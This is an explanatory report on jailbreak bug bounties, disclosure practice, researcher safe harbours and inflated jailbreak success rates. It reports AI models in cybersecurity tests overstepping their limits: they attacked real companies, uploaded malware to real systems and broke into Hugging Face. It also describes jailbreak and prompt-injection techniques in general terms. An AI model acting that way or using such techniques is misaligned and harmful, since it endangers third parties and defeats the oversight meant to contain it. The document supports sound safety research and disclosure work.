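Anthropic developed its approach through a series of tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. The program covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave participants early access and feedback on their attempts.

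Anthropic reported that 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all ten. However, this early version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A model that refuses almost everything is easy to defend, so the result gave little evidence about how well a version that customers would want to use would hold up.

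Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level using different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Anthropic estimates that participants had spent about 3,700 hours on it in total before anyone passed all eight levels.

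Four teams did so. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, although the two advertised prizes came to $30,000. It seems to have rewarded useful results that would have earned nothing under a strict first-winner rule.

The work was still cheap for Anthropic. The payouts averaged about $160 per participant and less than $15 per hour worked, since people carried on after the 3,700-hour mark. HackerOne's account includes a participant's praise for the "high return on investment". Anthropic certainly got a high return, but everyone outside the four winning teams earned nothing.

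In a third test, announced in May 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of another unreleased version, this time only for weapons questions. The top reward has risen from $15,000 to $35,000 in two years. This may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that Anthropic now values learning about them more.

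### How much a low count can show

The 2024 result did not establish that the classifiers could withstand any attack. In the later public demonstration, one of 339 participants or teams found a fully universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the 2024 test had also had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, the probability that none would succeed was (338/339)¹⁸³, or about 58%. Finding nothing was therefore the likelier result even if the first system was no stronger than the second.

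The comparison is rough because the systems, questions and participants differed. Anthropic had selected the first group for their experience, so their failure is more informative than the same number of failures by members of the public. Together, the two tests are good evidence that universal jailbreaks of these classifiers were rare and took a lot of effort, but they don't rule out that a better-paid or more patient attacker would have found one.

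A low count of rewarded findings can also mean that few people tried. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six findings and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit. The essay suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are robust, but adds that few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may be judging reports harshly. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

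### Does Anthropic pay for cyber jailbreaks?

Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered cyber jailbreaks, but its current invitation-only programme covers biology. A jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic then opened a separate programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model.

There is no public confirmation that this programme pays. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks "for our review" and does not mention a reward. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the launch and does not mention one either. HackerOne is best known for bounties, but it also hosts programmes that pay nothing, such as curl's since March. Anthropic could still be paying for some reports at its discretion.

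If this programme does not pay for cyber jailbreaks, someone who finds a serious one has no financial reason to report it there instead of announcing it publicly. That would be an odd gap, because a cyber jailbreak caused Anthropic far more trouble in 2026 than any publicly known biology jailbreak.

### Contests and paid testers

Some labs pay for attacks through contests that other companies run. Gray Swan held its largest so far, a $300,000 contest, on its relaunched Arena in October 2026. Contestants attacked AI agents using indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or forum post. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, the victim is usually the agent's own user rather than someone the user wants to harm. Labs are generally more willing to pay for these flaws than for ordinary jailbreaks.

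Gray Swan released new attack scenarios each week until 2 November, according to Kahn. A person had to direct every AI agent under test, and the company barred anyone who let an agent run out of control. It also offered beginners' challenges and training certificates, which gave people unlikely to win a prize a reason to take part. In the first Arena contest, in 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes but took many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Skilled contestants could usually break even those within about a day.

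Contests make it easier for sponsors to compare models, because everyone attacks the same targets under the same rules. But contestants choose which models to spend their time on, and if every successful attack earns equal credit, they will probably concentrate on the weaker ones. The total number of attempts would then overstate how thoroughly the strongest models were tested.

Contracted testers earn money whether they succeed or fail. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays for testers' time and gave a similar assurance. These testers have less reason to exaggerate a jailbreak than bounty hunters do, but those who hope for another contract may still want to please the lab.

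OpenAI's testers can publish findings from their own independent tests of a released model without permission. Results from before the release stay under an NDA unless OpenAI approves their publication. Both labs have the final say over what their own system or model cards include about outside tests. The longest continuous access either lab gave a tester before release was between two and three weeks.

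### What other companies accept

Most companies that sell AI products have no published position on jailbreaks. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 such companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They collected 168 documents in their search for each company's rules on reporting flaws. Two researchers separately classified a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, and one of them then classified the rest. The team also used archived web pages to track changes in the policies.

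The study found that 36% of the companies had no public way to report a flaw, while 40% ran a bounty that paid. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically, and these companies were far more likely to accept flaws that resembled traditional security problems than other kinds. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
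|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

How companies word their policies may matter as much as their willingness to pay. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data counts as a data leak under one policy and a prompt injection under another, and the finder is more likely to be paid for a data leak. Only 33 bounty programs published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

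Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company, mainly to refine its rewards and how it judges reports. Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws that describes each type. This gives finders a better idea of what they might earn than a bare list of what is in scope.

Three policies out of 11 understates how many companies pay for jailbreaks, because the study had no access to private programmes, which OpenAI uses to pay for biology jailbreaks. The data also end in August 2025, and 11 policies are too few to support a precise percentage. The study's clearest result is that someone who finds a jailbreak in an ordinary AI product usually has no published offer of payment to rely on.

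### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues quote two reasons Google gives for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The first reason comes from web security, where a flaw matters mainly if it lets an attacker harm another user, and someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing at them harms nobody else. The second is close to OpenAI's position in 2023. Other companies in the study excluded various AI flaws, not specifically jailbreaks, because they were hard to reproduce, had no measurable effect on security or simply reflected how language models behave.

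OpenAI (2026) still applies similar reasoning in its public Safety Bug Bounty. The program excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, and it requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. The 50% rule keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but the essay on AI safety bounties calls it "far too high of a burden", since a group trying to build a weapon would need a jailbreak to work only once.

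The essay argues that Google should at least pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. This answers Google's first reason well, because a biology jailbreak takes place in the attacker's own session but could harm people elsewhere. The second reason is also weaker than it sounds, because a lab can make a particular jailbreak much harder to use without preventing all others. Software companies pay for individual bugs even though they never expect to remove every one.

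Despite Google's policy, people who find Gemini jailbreaks can still sell them to Mozilla's 0DIN, which lists four Gemini models as covered, along with models from Meta and Microsoft.

Cost is a better argument for Google's position. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an average of $278 each. If Google had offered $20,000 for each of them, anyone with similar tools could have made a large profit, and reviewers would have had to sort through hundreds of variations on the same few ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood the same search, can offer large rewards with much less risk of paying them often. But Gemini also withstood the search in biology, so Google could probably afford a bounty limited to that field.

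## When do people who find a jailbreak report it, publish it or keep it?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately, submit it for a bounty, publish it immediately or after a delay, or tell nobody. They can also announce that they have found one without revealing the technique. None of these options reliably gives the finder all three of money, credit and legal safety.

| Choice | Money | Credit | Legal position |
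|---|---|---|---|
| Private report without a bounty | None | Only if the lab offers it | Unclear where a lab's policy excludes jailbreaks |
| Bounty under an NDA | Up to $50,000, if the lab accepts the finding | Little, since the finder cannot describe the work | Safest, within the programme's rules |
| Immediate post | None directly | Immediate | Weakest |
| Announcement without the technique | None directly | Immediate, though nobody can check the claim | Still weak, but attackers learn less |
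| Publication after a delay | Usually none | Later, often with better evidence | Better if the lab agrees to the date |
| Silence | None, unless the finder sells the jailbreak or saves it for a bounty | None | Little risk unless the lab notices the testing |

Jailbreak bounties usually pay people in exchange for confidentiality, but Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is an exception. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unpaid, but anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected labs. Anthropic's biology bounty pays well but allows almost none of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the US government's action over Fable 5, which they say gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports properly. That is plausible, though Anthropic may also think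 biology findings need to stay secret for longer.

### A report to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In September 2025, while working on ways to monitor AI agents for misbehaviour, Barton-Cooper noticed that a prompt written for that work could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two to three hours. Within about three days, Barton-Cooper had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models tested.

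In October Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) through the email address the company gives for problems with its models. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

xAI may still have acted on the report. Newer Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better when Barton-Cooper later tried it on them. Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer, to a cyber request. The improvement could equally have come from general work on safeguards, and xAI has not confirmed either explanation. FAR.AI found other universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 using few resources, so any fix was narrow. A finder who gets no reply does not learn whether the report led to a fix and has little reason to send another.

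Finders with contacts at the labs get replies but have little control over what happens next. In the experience of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, labs listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and never guarantee that they will act. To get attention for their findings, Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams, an option most independent researchers don't have.

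Google directs people who find a jailbreak to two reporting tools inside its products, both of which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. The first is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content. Users get no acknowledgement and can't track their report. The second is a form for unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right, it could still use the reports to watch for misuse in the meantime.

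These accounts come from two people with their own grievances and proposals, and Gleave's organisation would probably get more work if labs took outside findings more seriously. But readers can check most of what they say about reporting channels against the labs' public policies.

### The legal position of an uninvited tester

Researchers usually test whether a model will give dangerous answers by asking it for them, which labs' usage policies forbid. An attacker and a researcher may send identical prompts. The lab's monitoring system has only the prompts to distinguish them, so it may suspend both accounts.

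Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that labs' terms of service and enforcement discouraged good-faith testing, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some labs gave researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues thought this a poor substitute for independent testing because the labs chose who took part. Around that time, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

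Longpre and colleagues asked labs for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, like the one Anthropic offers to people who find software flaws. The second, which they call a technical safe harbour, protects testers' accounts. Researchers need both because an automated system can close their account halfway through a study even if the company has promised not to sue, and the company's lawyers can object to the published results even if the account stays open.

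One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that labs could give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Vouching favours people with institutional backing, and an appeal helps only after a suspension has interrupted the research. Neither would require a lab to answer dangerous questions, because it could keep blocking the prompts and change only how it treats the person who sent them.

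Other companies' safe harbours, like Anthropic's, may not cover jailbreaks, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that security policies often exclude them. Some policies also let the company alone decide whether a tester acted in good faith, so the tester has to trust the judgement of the company that the finding embarrasses.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to explain a weapon counts as research into a security flaw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that their difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. Most finders therefore have a more immediate worry about losing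 an account than about going to court.

A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), extended the argument to what happens after someone finds a flaw. Many flaws affect models from several companies, so reporting to one lab warns only some of those at risk. Each additional report means following another set of rules and dealing with another company that might object to the testing. A finder with limited time may reasonably report only to the most responsive lab, even if other labs' models are less secure.

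### Could liability explain the silence?

Labs have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting the risks of its models, because the record might later help to prove negligence. On this argument, a lab that discusses a jailbreak report in detail creates evidence that it knew about the weakness. If someone later uses that weakness to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could use the evidence to argue that the lab should have fixed it sooner.

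The argument better explains why a lab might avoid inviting reports than why it would ignore one. The finder has a copy of the report, and even an automatic reply helps show when the lab received it. A court may well think worse of a company that got a clear warning and did nothing than of one that investigated and fixed the problem imperfectly. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a lab to close its reporting channel or keep its replies short, but probably shouldn't advise it to leave a known weakness unfixed.

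Labs certainly care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI, then withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. But this concern does not show that any lab has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that a short-staffed or disorganised safety team could also leave reports unanswered, and that may be the more likely explanation for xAI's automatic reply.

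### Announcing a jailbreak without showing it

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but chose not to publish it. Pliny had made a public claim about Fable 5 the month before, so the news already had an audience.

A finder who announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the technique protects the public if it works. Withholding it also shields a weak jailbreak from scrutiny, and readers can't tell from the announcement which kind it is. The finder gets the attention on the day of the announcement, before anyone else has tested the technique. If it later turns out to work on only a few requests, the correction will probably reach fewer people than the original claim did.

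A finder who wants to be believed can post a hash of the prompt, as Charlie Miller did with his Linux exploit, though a hash proves only that the text existed, not that it worked. Redacted answers are better evidence, but readers still cannot tell how many attempts the finder made or whether the answers were accurate. The lab could also publicly confirm the finding, if the finder has sent it the details and the lab is willing.

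Barton-Cooper published more information about the jailbreak reported to xAI. After contacting the labs that had a reporting channel, Barton-Cooper described the technique in general terms, kept the prompt private, and gave success rates for 23 models from seven companies on 179 harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the prompt, but they can see how success was measured and which models resisted. Someone who had submitted the same finding to a bounty under an NDA would have needed the lab's consent to publish even this much.

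Public claims come mainly from finders who want credit. Someone who wants to keep misusing a jailbreak has good reason to say nothing, because an announcement may prompt the lab to search its logs. Some bounties have run for only a month or two, so an honest finder might also save a jailbreak for the next one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has acknowledged that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

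### The case for secrecy

Immediate publication gives attackers a working jailbreak before the lab can respond. Whether this does more harm than a private report depends on how quickly the lab would act on the report. Suppose ten people a day are already misusing an unpublished jailbreak, and the lab would take 60 days to block it after a private report. That is 600 person-days of misuse. If the finder publishes it instead, 500 people a day might use it, but the embarrassed lab blocks it in three days, for a total of 1,500 person-days. The private report is better in this case unless the lab would take more than 150 days, and the finder can't tell how long it will take if the lab never replies.

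The main reason to keep a software flaw's details private after a fix is that customers are slow to install the fix. That matters much less for closed AI models, but there are other reasons for secrecy. A fix may block the reported prompt without removing the weakness behind it, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. Developers also cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

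In Barton-Cooper's tests, recent Claude models resisted the jailbreak completely, but it still worked almost every time on the DeepSeek models tested and on Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning, answered 26 of 29 cyber requests. Publishing the prompt because one lab had fixed it would have exposed the other labs' models.

Old techniques can also become useful again, as they did when FAR.AI combined public ones. A detailed publication can therefore help attackers long after its original example stops working.

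However, keeping a jailbreak secret does not stop other people from having the same idea. Pliny independently published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 that used an approach similar to Barton-Cooper's. Barton-Cooper combined techniques that had all appeared in public research already, so an attacker could have assembled something similar without help. Public research also lets defenders test their models against known methods.

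These arguments support withholding the prompt and the harmful answers, perhaps indefinitely. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed, which models it affected or how long the lab took to respond. Attackers gain little from those facts, while customers and governments could use them to judge the lab.

A fixed deadline for disclosure can also work for AI models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Publishing the details carried less risk than publishing a universal biology jailbreak would, because the attack exposed training data rather than weapons advice.

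### When the tester has clients

Publishing a jailbreak can build an independent finder's reputation, but it can also drive away a paid testing firm's customers. The tests at Irregular in which models attacked real companies over an open internet connection involved no jailbreak, but they show how the risk of losing customers can affect disclosure.

The public learned of the problem in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
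|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents at Irregular |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
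| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta says one of its models hacked another company |
| 7 August | News report that Irregular will not say whether other clients were affected |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents after a report in The Wall Street Journal |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four labs about the issue in late July. In Anthropic's case, however, Anthropic warned Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had previously known about the open connection. OpenAI did hear from Irregular, which also mentioned related incidents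 at other labs (OpenAI, 2026). *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the date of Meta's statement.

By early August, Irregular knew more than the public did about how many labs were involved. When a journalist asked whether the three known clients were the only ones, a spokesperson would not "go into further details" because the investigation was continuing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September, the firm said it had notified the "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

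Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. Google had not yet commented. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular said it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". A reader who relied on the first statement would have concluded that the only labs involved were those that had already commented.

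A tester can have fair reasons to let its clients speak first. The clients may still be contacting victims, and a hurried announcement could reveal a weakness that remains open. But Irregular wrote that it had already fixed the problem and ensured that the affected parties knew. It could have given the number of labs without naming them. It may have held back because it feared offending a client, or because the mistake was partly its own. Outsiders cannot tell which motive applied, or whether its contracts left it any choice.

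Google's reasons for staying quiet are a little clearer. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google said the incidents had caused no damage, that Gemini had stopped after realising the companies were real, and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google had also made sure the three companies knew. These points bear on how badly Gemini behaved, but they don't address the separate concern that one supplier's mistake had affected four competing labs.

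The accounts also differ on how much went wrong. Irregular called the public disclosures "not materially separate incidents" and traced them to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic described three scenarios. In one, four runs attacked that website. In another, a model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and Anthropic's evidence supports him.

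Anthropic's fuller account was partly self-interested. The company stressed that its newest model had stopped on its own, and listed ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's. But it also gave dates and numbers, described the worst behaviour in detail and said it was discussing an outside review with METR. Readers could therefore disagree with Anthropic's interpretation, which is harder to do with Irregular's post.

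Labs don't pay the UK AI Security Institute for tests, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models. On 28 July, it detected models acting outside the limits of one of its own tests. It told OpenAI on 3 August and within days published a technical report that named the models, gave the number of incidents and committed the institute to an independent review. Dependence on labs therefore does not always prevent prompt disclosure, although a public body has less to lose commercially from admitting a mistake than a company does.

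Slow disclosure can leave similar problems undiscovered elsewhere. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI publicly described its own failure, and Anthropic's discovery led to the checks at Irregular. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

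## Why do jailbreak claims outrun their evidence?

A tester can greatly raise an attack success rate without finding a better attack, through grading and counting choices that look like technical details. Firms that sell protection and labs with a model to promote both have a reason to advertise the most striking figure.

### Raising the rate without improving the attack

The simplest way to grade a jailbreak is to search the model's answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this keyword method with two others by running eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks and for all eight.

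| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation looked like the best attack when answers were scored by keyword matching and the worst when they were scored by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the translated answers from one model and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English, without refusing or helping.

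More sophisticated graders also miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with the majority vote of human raters on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65%. At those rates, if 100 answers were harmful, the classifier would report about 117 successes and the least sensitive chat model about seven. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that automated graders did no better than chance, on average, when judging answers produced under attack.

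Repeated attempts raise the rate even with a perfect grader. Suppose each try at a forbidden question has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − 0.99ᴷ,

which is about 10% for ten tries, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. A tester who asks 100 such questions once each would expect to report a success rate of 1%. Another tester might ask each question 90 times, count it as broken if any answer gets through, and report about 60%. The model refuses 99 times out of 100 in both tests.

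The second figure is valid, since a real attacker can also keep trying, at least until the lab closes the account. It is misleading only if the tester leaves out the number of tries. But grading errors also accumulate over repeated tries. A grader that wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes would give a jailbreak that never works a 60% success rate over 90 tries.

Some tests use questions that a model has little reason to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly forbidden questions from a large earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the questions had succeeded without any jailbreak. They also checked the ten questions about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that an answer would clearly have broken it in one case, was borderline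 in seven and was plainly allowed in two.

Firms can also inflate a claim by publishing only their successes. If ten firms each try to jailbreak a new model ten times, and each try has a 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one firm will have a success to announce. Readers won't know about the 98 or so failures unless the firms report them too.

### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

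An early jailbreak paper reported that translating questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and illustrated this with the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the complete answers contained nothing anyone could use to make a bomb.

Souly and colleagues suspected that such exaggeration was common, so they assembled 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and built a grader. It gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. To test the grader, they collected ratings of 1,361 answers from five paid raters. Grading by searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, compared with 0.01 higher for the new grader.

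Of the 37 jailbreaks scored with the grader, only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, but an attacker who could pick the best method for each question would have averaged 0.95. Most of the jailbreaks were weaker than advertised, yet someone prepared to try all of them could still break the model easily.

Part of the explanation was that jailbreaks made models less competent. Souly and colleagues tried the same techniques on a model that another developer had trained not to refuse. The techniques that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers from this one.

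Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. Since it is hard to check whether bomb instructions are right, they made models refuse harmless mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions instead. They then tried eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. They defined the tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. One model normally solved about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak removed 91% of that accuracy, so the model got only about 8% right. Other jailbreaks cost almost nothing. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals showed no clear relationship with how useful the answers were, and larger models did not lose less.

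This reassuring result no longer holds for the best models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly techniques from experienced testers, on several generations of Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%, and the strongest attack reduced its accuracy by 2%. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain this finding, because Zhu and colleagues all work at Anthropic, which could defend its models more easily if jailbreaks still ruined the answers. However, the main tests used multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average.

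Critics who dismiss a 2026 jailbreak because the model's answers are probably useless are relying on old evidence. A capable model may well have produced good answers, though the finder still has to show that it did.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-known paper that rated one attack above another because its success rate was 89% and the other's was 31%. However, the first attack had 392 tries at each question, while the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival with a new drug against three-year survival with the old one.

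They also tried a much cruder approach on Llama 2, an older Meta model, asking each of the original questions 50 times with the model's randomness turned up. They got at least one apparent success on 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the study they were examining had scored 88% on the same model. The two graders were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success that seemed to come from clever jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues tried each request 100 times without a jailbreak, at an ordinary randomness setting. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the language-model grader.

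The number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional one had a single try. When both could generate at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the limit on answers may not account for the whole reversal. *MT-JailBench* (2026) addresses the same problem in jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, where a higher success rate may come from better prompts or simply from a larger search.

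Using one grader for everything does not solve the problem, because it may make different mistakes on different models. The expected result is

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second model was safer, when the only difference was in the grading.

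### When exaggeration pays

None of this requires bad intentions. Academic researchers with no product to sell published many of the exaggerated success rates that Souly and colleagues criticised. But incentives affect which figure a finder chooses to report and how hard they look for mistakes in it.

Let G be what an inflated claim earns beyond what an accurate one would, L the loss if someone exposes it, and q the chance that someone does. Exaggeration pays when

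(1 − q) × G > q × L.

Suppose that announcing "we broke the new model in a day" brings a firm $40,000 more in sales than "we got one harmful answer after an unknown number of tries". If being exposed would leave the firm $160,000 worse off than if it had made the modest claim, exaggerating pays on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. If the wording is vague enough to defend afterwards, exposure might leave the firm only $10,000 worse off, and exaggerating pays up to an 80% chance. The word "jailbreak" makes a claim easier to defend because almost any unwanted answer fits someone's definition of it.

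The formula probably understates the temptation to exaggerate, because it assumes that a firm gains nothing if it is caught. A correction months later does not take back the sales or news coverage from launch week. If the firm keeps the gain either way, it comes out ahead by exaggerating whenever G exceeds q × L, which is always true in the second case.

Exaggerated jailbreak claims are also unlikely to be exposed, even when no one is being dishonest. Responsible finders withhold the prompt, and the lab may have changed the model by the time anyone tries to repeat the test. A rival testing firm could check the claim but may be promoting a similar one. The lab has the best evidence, but it is the least credible judge because the claim is about its own model.

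### A race to break GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft both boasted about the model's safety, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). At least three companies that sell security products or services soon announced that they had jailbroken it. SPLX called the unmodified model "nearly unusable for enterprise", and SecurityWeek used the phrase in its headline, *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. Tenable reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail from the model within 24 hours.

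NeuralTrust, a Barcelona start-up, got GPT-5 to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes a manual test with a single objective and reports the result as "Successful instance observed", without giving the number of attempts. Jordà openly calls the results qualitative. One success is enough to show that a jailbreak is possible, but not that the model was jailbroken "with ease". The post closes by recommending red-teaming and an AI gateway (a filter between a company and the models it uses), both of which NeuralTrust sells.

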